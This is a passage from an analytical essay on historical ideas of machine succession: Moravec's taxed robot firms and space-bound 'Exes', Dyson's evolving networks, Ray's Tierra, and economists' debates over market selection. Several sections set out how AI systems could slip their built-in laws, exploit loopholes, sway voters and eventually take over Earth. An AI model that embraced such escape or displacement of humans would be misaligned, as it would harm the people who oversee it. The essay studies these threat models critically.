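|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6–5.3) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Pliocene (5.3–2.6) | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Early and middle Pleistocene (2.6–0.126) | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The southern natives suffered badly, but the timing of their losses does not fit Moravec's account. At the Pliocene rates, about 42% of the southern genera alive at the start of the period would have survived to its end, against about 62% of the northern ones. The heaviest losses came while northern genera were still crossing rarely. When they began to cross about twenty times as often, the southern extinction rate fell back to roughly the northern one. Southern genera also moved north nearly as readily as northern genera moved south, at a rate of 0.60 in the Pleistocene, but fewer of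 them were left to move.

Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a cooler, drier climate may have caused some of the losses. In the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite struck the region. Most of the fossils come from temperate lowlands, though, so events in the tropics may have been different.

Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, found that the number of kinds of northern carnivore had no effect on how fast sparassodonts died out, although predators look like the best case for competitive exclusion because northern cats and dogs took over the sparassodonts' way of life. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which three sabre-toothed predators lived: the sparassodont Thylacosmilus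 and two species of Smilodon, a northern cat. One of the cats lived in mostly different climates. The other could have lived in the same climate as Thylacosmilus, but it has left no known fossils in Argentina, the only country where Thylacosmilus has been found. The evidence is thin, with only 20 records of Thylacosmilus, but it gives no support to the idea that the cats drove it out.

Northern animals may still have done harm in other ways. Carrillo and colleagues think it more plausible that northern predators ate the native hoofed animals, which had not evolved alongside these predators, than that northern grazers outcompeted them. In an interview, *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo added disease to the possible causes and called the story of less competitive southern mammals oversimplified. Today 45% of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants.

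The history of these mammals therefore gives little support for Moravec's certainty. The newcomers may mostly have filled niches that were already empty for other reasons, and many native mammals lived alongside them for a very long time. But his argument about prices requires only that robot firms and people need the same scarce things, and that the firms can always pay more.

Moravec thought people would have some "breathing room", because governments interfere with markets, above all by collecting taxes. He wrote that with sensible taxes, people could live in high style on the work of robots, "perhaps for a long while".

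### Living on taxes, around 2050

Moravec compared retired humanity to the citizens of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money pays for foreign workers and gives citizens free schooling, free health care and undemanding jobs. He argued that people were well suited to idleness, because a hunter-gatherer in a good location could get several days' food in an afternoon. The Gulf states show how well a small group can live while it controls a source of wealth, but Moravec's robots, unlike the Gulf's foreign workers, would be far more intelligent than the citizens they supported.

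Moravec expected big cities to empty as people no longer needed to live near work, and countries to give way to tribes. Some tribes would share a place and others only an interest, like the discussion groups of Usenet, an early computer network with about ten million subscribers in 1993. Each tribe would tax the robot firms on its territory and share out the money.

Moravec thought taxes would be a firm's biggest expense and that its income would come mostly from human customers. But if people have no income except the pension, they buy the firms' products with money the firms paid in tax. The firms as a group are therefore giving the products away, and would lose nothing by stopping. Each firm still has a reason to compete for customers, because one that sells too little cannot pay its taxes and closes. People would therefore still decide which firms survive, as a breeder decides which animals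 do, but only because the law gives them money to spend.

Human voters would make that law, and their main job would be to protect their pensions. Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote, which he wrote would be "one of the very few advantages humans retain". He expected people to feel little guilt about this, because they could build a robot to enjoy its servitude, much as evolution has produced worker ants that serve their colony.

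Voters could fine or dissolve a company that misbehaved, pay other companies to use force against it, or alter its software. Moravec's main safeguard was to build the law into the companies from the start. A company's mind would have a very powerful part that made plans and predicted their results, and a much simpler part that rated the results as good or bad. People would write the law into the simple part, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. This part might contain the whole of corporate law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. Such a company would have no wish to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. If one went wrong anyway, police clauses would oblige the others to act together against it.

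This design relies on a simple set of rules to judge the proposals of a much cleverer planner. Moravec expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of the laws at times, and thought people would need a while to adjust the wording. But a company that finds a legal way to cut its tax bill can undercut its rivals, so competition would reward companies for finding loopholes even if they all sincerely obeyed the rules. In *Superhumanism*, a profile of Moravec for *Wired*, Platt (1995) objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair the failures of the first, and that the whole system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and added that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

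Tribes would also struggle to keep tax rates up. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its firms away, and Moravec thought this would teach tribes to expect less, but he did not consider how far rates might fall. If firms can move freely, each tribe can attract them by taxing slightly less than its neighbours, and the rate may keep falling, as the price does between Bertrand's two merchants. In the interview with Blair, Moravec acknowledged that the system would need "a little bit of human collusion", and suggested that international bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank could protect countries too weak to protect themselves. A tax cartel would have to include nearly every tribe, since one tribe that stayed out could attract the firms of all the others.

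Moravec also expected companies to study human psychology in detail and steer their customers with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about sales, but these customers are also the voters who set the taxes, and he did not explain why firms wouldn't learn to influence their votes too. The built-in laws might forbid this, if voters asked for such a ban while they were still able to.

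### Exes

Moravec's pension system would push the most advanced machines off the Earth. Companies would need huge research projects to win over increasingly jaded customers, but the tribes would heavily tax large or dangerous facilities on Earth, so space would be cheaper. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would use local materials and energy to grow into a research station of almost any size. The station would send new designs home and receive news of what customers liked.

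The station would keep serving people on Earth as long as its parent company lasted. But companies in Moravec's economy fail whenever customers lose interest in them, and a failed company could leave its research division running in space with nobody in charge. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Voters and customers control companies by letting the bad ones close, and each closure might release another of these divisions.

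Moravec called such divisions Exes, short for ex-companies, and expected ex-humans to join them. He thought people should be free to improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits, but that a person who became a robot of unlimited power would be too dangerous to keep on Earth. Anyone who wanted to exceed those limits would give up the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive complete freedom and enough money to set up a home in space. Voters might let them leave behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

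Ex-humans would have no built-in laws. Ex-companies would start out with such laws, but would seldom meet the people and taxes the laws dealt with, and would keep rewriting themselves without voters to check the changes. Some Exes would settle near a planet or the sun, and others would leave for the stars. They would trade inventions, merge, divide and absorb each other. Neighbours would probably consume any Ex that failed to keep up, and use its materials, energy and better ideas.

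Moravec thought Exes could plan their own evolution and so make changes no animal could, such as replacing their whole substance while keeping a successful design. But he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because no mind can foresee everything that will happen to beings more complex than itself. Entities that made big mistakes, or too many small ones, would perish.

In Moravec's account, human customers would no longer choose which Exes survived. An Ex would constantly change its detailed design but rarely its basic principles, which he called its constitution. Occasionally it might alter its constitution slightly or adopt part of another's. Exes with more effective constitutions would slowly become more numerous and widespread, and those with bad ones would die out. Exes would mostly rebuild themselves and seldom have offspring, so a successful one might live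 for ages without descendants. But constitutions would still vary, persist and spread at different rates as Exes divided, founded colonies and copied each other, which would satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

Moravec still expected Exes to behave decently on the whole. Ex-companies would keep much of their old corporate law because they could not predict the effects of dropping it. They would also live practically forever and remember billions of others, so a cheat would struggle to find trading partners. This gives Exes a good reason to be honest with each other, but it does much less to protect people on Earth, who would have little to trade, unless Exes also shunned those that treated the weak badly.

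Distance would protect Earth for a time, as would the ample room and sunlight in space. Moravec also suggested widening the police clauses into a planetary defence run by the companies on Earth. But he thought the space economy would grow faster than Earth's, because it would have fewer rules and fiercer competition. He gave no growth rates, but the balance could change quickly. If, for example, the Exes began with a millionth of Earth's resources and doubled them every two years, while Earth's doubled every ten, they would draw level after 50 years and have 256 times as much as Earth 20 years later.

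Moravec told Platt that the Exes would soon turn all the material around them into machines and use all the available sunlight. Because competition would reward intelligence above everything else, they would shrink their parts and convert inert matter into computers. A dense region of thinking machinery would expand towards Earth, and its inhabitants would eventually want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". The 1993 essay was a little less definite, and warned that people who stayed too long on Earth before becoming Exes might routinely be eaten. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article about *Robot*, also mentions the milder possibility that people might live like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets.

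By this stage, none of the medium-run protections would work. The Exes' built-in laws would have worn away, the Exes would not answer to human voters, and the distance between them and Earth would be shrinking. Moravec could have proposed banning factories in space or the building of seed colonies, but he wanted the expansion and regarded the Exes as humanity's continuation. He put the probability of his projected future at 50% or more.

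Moravec did not think people would be lost completely. He told Platt that machines with enormous computing power could simulate human society in every detail with very little effort. They would want to because people were their past, and "they will be interested in us for the same reason" that people are interested in the origins of life on Earth. Bernal had likewise expected curiosity to protect ordinary people in his human zoo. But biologists can study the origins of life without keeping the first organisms alive or trying to bring them back.

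## Intelligence evolving in computer networks: George Dyson and the 1990s

Moravec expected humanity's successors to begin as machines that companies design, own and eventually lose control of. George Dyson, an American writer on the history of technology, thought the successor might be the worldwide computer network, which nobody had designed as a whole. Salon's 1997 article *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, which includes an interview with him, says that Dyson, the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson, grew up at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where parts of early computers lay rusting in barns. His book *Darwin Among the Machines*, published the same year, took much of its biology from Barricelli, who had found that complex patterns arose when simpler ones joined together.

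### Code that spreads and combines

Dyson started from the way programmers reuse each other's work. The first computers obeyed only a short list of basic instructions. Programmers found useful sequences of these instructions and kept them as subroutines that other programs could share. They built subroutines into programming languages, and used those languages to write larger programs. IBM's 650 computer came with 6,000 lines of code in 1954. OS/360, the operating system IBM released in 1966, had nearly 400,000 instructions at first and 2 million by the early 1970s. Computers that could not run the popular languages lost their buyers and disappeared.

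Copying then became easier. From the 1970s people passed programs around on floppy disks, and successful code outlived the companies that wrote it. Bell Labs researchers began writing the Unix operating system in 1969, and software descended from it runs every iPhone today. Once the internet linked computers together, a useful program could run in millions of places at once, much as the same genes work in every cell of a body. Dyson expected the next step to come from languages such as Java, whose programs run on many kinds of computer. Pieces of code from different makers could then join across the network into larger wholes, as single cells once joined to form animals and plants.

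Dyson called people "symbiotic hosts" in this process. They build, power and repair the computers, and copy whatever code makes their lives more comfortable. In return, he argued, the code gains increasingly detailed control over conditions in the human world, which helps it spread further.

Salon quotes the book's claim that "All intelligence is collective". No single neuron is intelligent, but a brain made of billions of them is. Dyson thought that people and computers together could form an intelligence in the same way, and that anyone who tested the machines one at a time might miss it. This is a fair warning, but it makes the idea hard to test, because no failure by a single machine would count against it. The selection he described also works on one program at a time. People keep the programs that work and delete the rest, which makes programs better at satisfying their users but need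 not make the whole network more intelligent.

The philosopher Peter Suber made a similar complaint in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*. He called the thesis plausible and important, but thought Dyson had confined it to a few brief, sometimes oracular remarks at the ends of chapters that were otherwise about history.

### Partners, cells and forgotten skills

Dyson expected people to keep working inside the network, whereas Moravec expected them to become pensioners. Dyson told Salon that the Net "wouldn't function for a minute" without all the people sitting at their desks. Butler had warned that people were becoming slaves to machines, but Dyson thought people and machines could be partners.

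Dyson was less comforting about what people would lose in a partnership with machines. He told Salon that when single-celled organisms gave way to many-celled ones, it was "the end of freedom" for the single cells, and that people had reached the same stage. A liver cell gets food and protection from the body, but chemical signals control when it divides and when it dies. Dyson said that whether the change was good or bad depended entirely on one's point of view. He thought people naturally felt threatened because they were loyal to their own form of life.

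In a passage quoted in Richard Mateosian's *IEEE Micro* review of the book, Dyson describes a game with three players: human beings, nature and machines. He sides with nature, and adds that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". Mateosian found no definite predictions in the book, so this is best read as a suspicion about where things were heading.

Salon's reviewer also drew from the book a warning that people might become duller as the network became cleverer. Dyson liked to point out that babies have more neurons than adults and lose the ones they do not use. This is a weak argument about evolution, because the next generation starts again with a full set. His kayaks are a better example. He repaired them partly because a 10,000-year-old tradition of kayak design was in danger of disappearing. People can lose a skill like that in a single generation if nobody teaches it,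 without any change in their genes, even while the network stores more information than ever.

### Whether copied code reproduces

Dyson raised the obvious objection that people design and copy software, whereas in nature an impartial environment selects among random variations, and organisms reproduce without engineers. He replied that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA rather than to an organism, and DNA doesn't copy itself unaided either. A cell supplies the energy and equipment, and uses the DNA's instructions to build an approximate likeness of itself. So he thought software's dependence on a host strengthened the analogy with life.

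The reply works for copying, as Butler's example of the clover and the bee did, but it doesn't address design. Selection explains less of the result when programmers produce good variants on purpose.

Software also differs from DNA in a way that matters a great deal for succession. A bacterium's DNA includes instructions for making the whole cell, including the proteins that copy DNA, whereas a word processor contains no instructions for making a computer or the power station that supplies it. Software is therefore closer to a virus, which carries its own genes but needs a cell's equipment to copy them. Dyson conceded that most software is "parasitic (or symbiotic)" in this way, so, like the clover, it can spread but cannot outlast its helpers.

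His father Freeman Dyson's theory of the origin of life suggests how software might escape this dependence. Freeman proposed that life began twice. One kind of creature took in energy and split into rough likenesses of itself. Another kind copied itself exactly but could not use energy, and may have started as a parasite inside the first. Natural selection as we know it began after the two merged. In the 1990s, George Dyson saw the same two halves in computers, which used energy, and code, which replicated.

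For these halves to merge as fully as they did in a cell, code would have to direct the making of computers. Barricelli came close to this idea in a 1985 remark that Dyson quotes. He imagined people sending each other programs instead of written explanations, so that a computer-controlled factory could build whatever machine the program described. If the machine were a computer and the factory could also build factories, software would carry a description of its own host, as von Neumann's automaton did. Much factory equipment already runs on software, but people still build the factories.

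### Thomas Ray's digital organisms

While Dyson was writing, Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had spent years studying tropical forests, was trying to make code evolve without programmers. Around 1990, at the University of Delaware, he built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a virtual computer, which is a program that imitates a computer nobody has built. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the organisms' energy and memory as their living space. Ray put one program, 80 instructions long, into a memory with room for about 60,000. The program only copied itself. Random errors altered some of the copies, and a routine called the reaper killed organisms to make room for new ones.

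Ray had to design Tierra's language to tolerate random changes, which almost always break ordinary programs. Many real computers use 32-bit instructions, which allows about four billion different instructions, and some of these contain exact memory addresses that are useless if a single digit changes. Tierra's language has 32 instructions of five bits each, so changing any bit produces another valid instruction. A program that needs to jump to other code gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the system looks for the nearest matching pattern in either direction.

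Parasites that Ray had not programmed evolved because of this way of searching. Some organisms lost the code for copying themselves but still reproduced, because the search found the matching pattern in a neighbour and they ran the neighbour's copying code. These parasites were shorter and faster to copy. Organisms immune to them then appeared, followed by parasites that could get round the immunity. Hyper-parasites appeared later, used the parasites' processor time to reproduce, and drove them to extinction. The survivors included organisms that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats then invaded the groups.

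The smallest organism to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Nobody had programmed the system to shorten a program. Nearly all of these adaptations, however, were ways of copying faster or exploiting neighbours. Ray wrote in a later report, *Evolution of Complexity*, that every run of the original Tierra eventually entered permanent stasis, and that individual organisms generally became no more complex. Barricelli's rows of numbers had often ended in much the same way.

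Ray's explanation was that a program of twenty to sixty instructions that copies itself quickly will beat any longer program, since the longer one takes more time to copy and gains nothing from its extra abilities. He concluded that organisms needed a world in which being more complicated helped them. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) suggested using the internet. Volunteers would run Tierra on thousands of computers when the machines were idle, and the organisms could travel between them. Most people sleep at night, so spare processor time would move round the planet with the darkness. An organism that could sense where the spare time was and follow it would have an advantage over one that only copied itself.

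Ray wanted to let the organisms in the reserve evolve by natural selection and then look for useful ones, as early farmers did with wild plants and wolves. He reasoned that a breeder can only improve what already exists. People know how to turn poor wild corn into good corn, he pointed out, but they would not know how to breed algae into corn, and somebody who had seen only algae could not imagine corn. Companies could capture promising programs, breed them, "neuter" them so that they could no longer reproduce, and sell them.

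Ray took containment seriously. A real computer can't run the organisms' instructions, so outside Tierra they are only data. Sun Microsystems, a computer company, hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the plan. Ray was more worried that the volunteers would get bored, and thought they might switch Tierra off within days, weeks or months if it gave them nothing in return. Although the organisms would be free inside the reserve, they would survive only as long as people found them interesting or useful, as would Dyson's code.

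Ray tested the idea on a smaller scale with a system he described in his *Network Tierra FAQ* as working but not ready to distribute. The starting organism had ten parallel parts, which he compared to cells. Two of them copied the program, and eight collected information about other machines and worked out where to send the offspring. Ray and Hart (1999) reported in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* that the organisms evolved various ways of foraging for processor time. In one lineage the sensing work split between two groups of cells, which raised the number of cell types from two to three.

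That is a real increase in complexity, but far from the explosion of animal life that Ray hoped to imitate. He wrote that evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. He also wrote that evolution might be capable of "magnificent creations" in living matter but not in computers, though he thought there was no evidence yet either way. Evolution from small, self-copying programs has still not produced anything like general intelligence.

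### Handing over the blueprints

Ray took people out of the process from the start, but Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, expected them to leave it gradually. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, who worked at a law firm, wrote the paper for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They forecast that within fifty to a hundred years artificial organisms would reproduce and evolve beyond their original designs.

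Farmer and Belin's nearest example was the computer virus. They listed eight properties of living things, including self-reproduction, a stored description of the organism and an ability to respond to its surroundings, and found that viruses had most of them. In the autumn of 1988 one such program had spread across a network linking American universities and laboratories and brought many of their computers to a standstill. But Farmer and Belin admitted that viruses evolved mainly because programmers altered them, since random changes nearly always destroyed a virus. Most changes to viruses since then have also come from the people who write them.

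Farmer and Belin had a better argument about ordinary products. Engineers already change a car's blueprint for each new model, using what they learned from the last one. This resembles the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Evolution of this kind is much faster than evolution that depends on chance mutations. At first, people would make all the changes for commercial reasons. But a tool that could adjust its own blueprint would be more useful than one that needed an engineer to do it, so Farmer and Belin expected economic pressure to give products control of their own blueprints. They wrote that this "may engender competition with humans" once machines matched or surpassed people at processing information.

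This fills a gap in Dyson's account by explaining why hosts would give up control of what they copy. It also depends on buyers choosing machines that redesign themselves, which they may not want to do, because a car that redesigns itself is harder to insure, repair and trust than one whose engineers can explain it. Some programs, however, do help to write their next version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, does what Farmer and Belin described, although its researchers still choose the tests that decide which changes survive.

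Farmer and Belin were most afraid of military uses. They wrote that once self-reproducing weapons existed, governments might be unable to dismantle them even if they agreed to.

### Networks that wake up

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists computer networks among four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, suggested that large networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The other three routes were intelligent computers, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. By "singularity" he meant a point beyond which existing ideas about the future stop working, because minds cleverer than ours are driving events. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived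 before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought the internet, as a tool combining people and machines, was progressing fastest and might lead to the singularity first. He believed computer systems were already so complicated that they would break down without the "group mind" of Usenet, where administrators answered each other's questions. This was collective problem-solving, but it was modest evidence for his view, because each answer still came from a person who understood the problem.

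He also recommended letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see what they could do together. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players consulted computers, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess is an unusually well-defined task, but there the partnership was a step toward machines playing better alone. That is a problem for anyone who expects Dyson's partnership to last because the network needs people.

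Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, described the network as already becoming a mind. In a passage from *Out of Control* (1994) that Elon University includes in a collection of predictions, he wrote of "machines that become alive, smart, and evolve" and of a global mind made from computers, telephones and human brains. He thought its lack of a central "I" or headquarters would be the hardest thing to understand about it.

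Companies develop and control the AI that arrived. A company collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and uses thousands of chips in its data centres to adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until the network predicts that text well. The company then trains the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. It decides what to train for, when to stop and whether to release the result. The most capable models mostly stay on servers that the company owns or rents, where people send them messages, instead of spreading from host to host as Dyson expected.

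Some companies publish their models for anybody to download. People alter these models, merge them and publish the results, which is close to Dyson's picture of code that spreads by copying and combining. But nearly all such models descend from a few originals that only well-funded organisations could afford to train.

The network did supply the text that language models learned from, which hundreds of millions of people had written. Dyson and Kelly were therefore right that the new intelligence would draw on a vast number of human contributions. They did not foresee that a few firms would gather these contributions in one place.

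Kelly now regards these systems as a vindication. *Still Out of Control* (Kelly, 2026) calls neural networks "the prime example of bottom-up, distributed, decentralized, emergent systems". This describes their inner workings, since no programmer writes the connections and no single connection holds an idea, but not how they are created. The essay also says that nobody has yet made an AI that can make itself smarter, although this seems close. The amount of research that OpenAI's agents were doing by October suggests that it is even closer.

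AI agents may bring back part of Dyson's vision. They browse websites, write and run programs, buy things and exchange messages with other agents, and no one plans the combined result. But many of them run on the same few models and differ mainly in their instructions, memories and tools. If agents began copying useful tools and instructions from each other, these could evolve much as Dyson described, and far faster than software that spread by floppy disk. The underlying models would still change only when a company trained new ones.

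### People and AI as one organism

Dyson's comparison between people and the cells of a body has since become a question in evolutionary biology. Several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when free-living bacteria became mitochondria and single cells became animals. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, discusses a framework that compares increasingly close ties between people and AI with these transitions, and asks whether they could produce a new evolutionary individual. Shi adds that such a composite would not necessarily have a mind of its own. Dyson and Kelly moved quickly from a network that evolves to a network that thinks, but a lasting union can exist without thinking, as a lichen does.

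In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the microbiologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that selection could act on a person and an AI as a pair if the ways they affect each other's success passed to the next generation. Children already resemble their parents, so someone would only need to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to the children's. Suppose one family's AI is unusually good at keeping its members healthy, and the children inherit a copy of it along with the family's genes. If such families raise more children, the combination spreads. Rainey thinks that customs or institutions could impose this pattern of inheritance without any change in human biology.

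Nothing like this custom exists on any scale today. A child who starts using an AI service gets the same model as everyone else, and the company replaces it for parents and children alike. This affects whether the partnership would be good for people. Mitochondria pass from mother to child, so a mitochondrion that reduces the mother's chances of having children also reduces its own chances of being passed on. A flu virus spreads between strangers and can do well even if its host does badly. AI services are more like the flu in this respect, because they spread from company to customer and can gain users whether or not they help those users raise families.

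Even with the right custom, selection on families would be slow. If one family in a hundred had a better combination of genes and AI that gave them 10% more surviving children than other families in every generation, those families would take about 48 generations, or some 1,350 years, to make up half the population. The AI would have to stay recognisably the same throughout, but companies now replace their models several times a year.

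## Whether markets select as nature does: economists since 1950

Companies come and go much faster than human generations, so competition between companies looks like a quicker route to succession than competition between families. Butler's manufacturer must buy better machines or be ruined, and Moravec's robot firms outbid people for land and energy. Hendrycks imagines companies handing their decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to their rivals, and concludes that natural selection will then shape the AIs. All three treat market competition as natural selection, and economists have argued since 1950 about whether that is justified.

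### Survival without foresight

The American economist Armen Alchian wanted to explain how economists could predict what firms do when nobody in business can foresee the future. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the textbook assumption that every firm chooses whatever brings the most profit, because each choice has a range of possible results and no owner can know in advance which choice will turn out best. He argued that economists could do without the assumption as long as firms differ and the loss-making ones disappear.

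He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though they may look wise. If the petrol moves to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed direction.

Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already employed fewer workers for each machine now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers. A fall in the price of machines should have the same effect. Automation can therefore spread through an industry without any owner deciding to replace workers.

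Alchian made only limited claims for such selection. A firm survives by making a profit, which requires it only to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. Long survival does not prove merit either, because it can come from chance. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reckoned that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, if the players left the game to their heirs.

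Milton Friedman went further in 1953, claiming that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each one had worked out where it would get the most sunlight, because leaves in the shade do badly. In the same way, he argued, a business whose behaviour happens to maximise its returns will prosper and expand, and one whose behaviour doesn't will lose resources.

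Forecasts of succession depend on whether Alchian or Friedman is right. A firm that keeps some workers out of loyalty, or leaves some land to people who cannot pay the full price, can survive in Alchian's economy if it still makes a profit, but in Friedman's it loses ground to a firm that does neither. Moravec's prediction that a free market would squeeze people out of existence holds only if selection is as strict as Friedman's.

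### Habits, growth and beliefs

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined the assumptions behind Friedman's argument. Selection can favour a way of doing business only if firms stick to it. If Alchian's travellers picked a new road at random every morning, those who found petrol on Monday would be no more likely than the rest to find it on Tuesday. Selection also requires successful firms to use their profits to grow, but owners may prefer to spend them. And where large firms have lower costs than small ones, a wasteful large firm can ruin a well-run newcomer.

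Sidney Winter and his fellow economist Richard Nelson later built a theory that met the first of these difficulties, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They gave firms routines, meaning settled ways of hiring, pricing, making things and deciding what to invest in. Routines play the part of genes because they last while employees come and go. In their models, profitable firms expand, so their routines govern more of the industry, while firms with poor profits look for better routines by altering their own or copying another firm's. One version produced growth in output, wages and capital that broadly resembled American figures for 1909 to 1949.

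But their firms have no offspring, and they change on purpose, usually when they are in trouble, whereas mutations in animals are no more frequent when the animal needs them. As with web browsers, selection therefore explains less of the result than it does in animals.

Friedman's reasoning also suggests that people with mistaken beliefs will lose their money to people who know better. Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when that happens. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two traders bet all their money on every toss. The first knows the odds and puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The second thinks the coin is fair and splits the money equally. The pot is divided in proportion to how much each trader bet on the winning side. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60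 heads, the ratio is about 7.5 times what it was at the start.

Another trader might also know the true odds but stake everything on heads because it is the better bet. The first tail leaves this trader with nothing, while the one who is wrong about the coin keeps playing. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that accurate beliefs do not guarantee survival, since a trader must also divide the stakes well. In 2006 they found that traders with accurate beliefs win if all traders are equally patient and can trade on every possible event. If some risks cannot be traded, a mistaken trader may win, such as an optimist who saves more because they expect high returns. So the firms that survive a race to automate may not be the ones that judged the machines correctly.

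A good deal of inefficiency also persists in real markets. In 2004 the economist Chad Syverson found that, among factories operating in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, one near the top of the productivity range produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

### How much selection does

An industry can change because some firms grow faster than others, or because firms change their ways. George Price, an American scientist working in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two:

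change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

For an industry, z is some trait of a firm, such as the share of its work that machines do. The growth factor w is the firm's size next year divided by its size this year, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which measures how much growth and the trait vary together across firms. Δz is the change in a firm's trait during the year, and E is the average over all firms. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change inside firms, including whatever they copy from each other.

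Suppose that three firms start at the same size, and that the more automated ones grow faster.

| Firm | Work done by machines | Growth factor | Share of industry a year later | Work done by machines if laggards copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.00 | 31.7% | 26% |
| B | 50% | 1.05 | 33.3% | 53% |
| C | 80% | 1.10 | 34.9% | 80% |

The average growth factor is 1.05. Firm A is 0.3 below average in automation and 0.05 below average in growth. Firm C is above average by the same amounts, and firm B is average in both. The covariance is (0.3 × 0.05 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.05) / 3 = 0.01, and dividing by 1.05 gives about 0.0095. A year of competition therefore raises the industry's automation from 50% to just under 51%.

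In the last column, A and B have each closed a tenth of the gap separating it from C. A gains 0.06 and B gains 0.03, so the second term is (1.00 × 0.06 + 1.05 × 0.03) / 3, divided by 1.05, or about 0.029. Copying has raised average automation about three times as much as selection has. That ratio depends on the copying rate, which is invented. If A and B closed only 3% of the gap each year, the two effects would be about equal. If the growth factors stayed the same, selection alone would take 41 years to bring the industry to 75% automation, and copying alone would take about 17.

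Copying also removes the differences that selection works on. Once A and B have caught up with C, automation no longer makes any of them grow faster than the others, and all three survive.

The workers fare worse, though. If the amount of work grows with the size of the firm, selection alone raises the industry's human work by 3% over the year, because the whole industry grows by 5%. With copying added, the firms survive but shed jobs, and human work falls by 3%.

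The same year's change can also be described entirely as selection if we count tasks instead of firms and treat a task that passes from a person to a machine as one human task lost and one machine task gained. Machine tasks then multiply by 1.13 and human tasks by 0.97. No task changes type, so the second term is zero and the first accounts for the whole rise of about 0.039. Alchian had something like this in mind when he named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Machines can take over an industry without any firm driving out another if the firms copy each other's purchases.

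### Trade and predation

This arithmetic doesn't show how harshly markets treat the losers. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that market selection is gentler than selection in nature. They wanted to know which kind of competition would make software solve problems.

Animals feed on organisms that resist being eaten, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour. Plants also compete wastefully. Trees build huge columns of wood to reach light before their neighbours do, when a low carpet of moss or grass could catch the same light with much less material. In an ideal market, nobody can take anything by force. If markets worked as food chains do, Miller and Drexler wrote, people would drive cars stolen from dealers who had themselves raided the factories. Instead, a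 seller has to offer a buyer something the buyer values more than the money, so sellers advertise and open shops to find buyers, whereas prey hide from predators.

Fraud is still possible, but they expected markets to limit it. Their model was a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs repeatedly played a game that rewards cheating in any single round but cooperation over many. When Axelrod let successful programs multiply, programs that cheated spread at first by exploiting those that always cooperated. Once few of those were left, TIT FOR TAT, which cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move, drove out the cheats. Customers who notice fraud and shop elsewhere should likewise give honest sellers an advantage. This works less well when a customer buys only once or cannot judge the goods.

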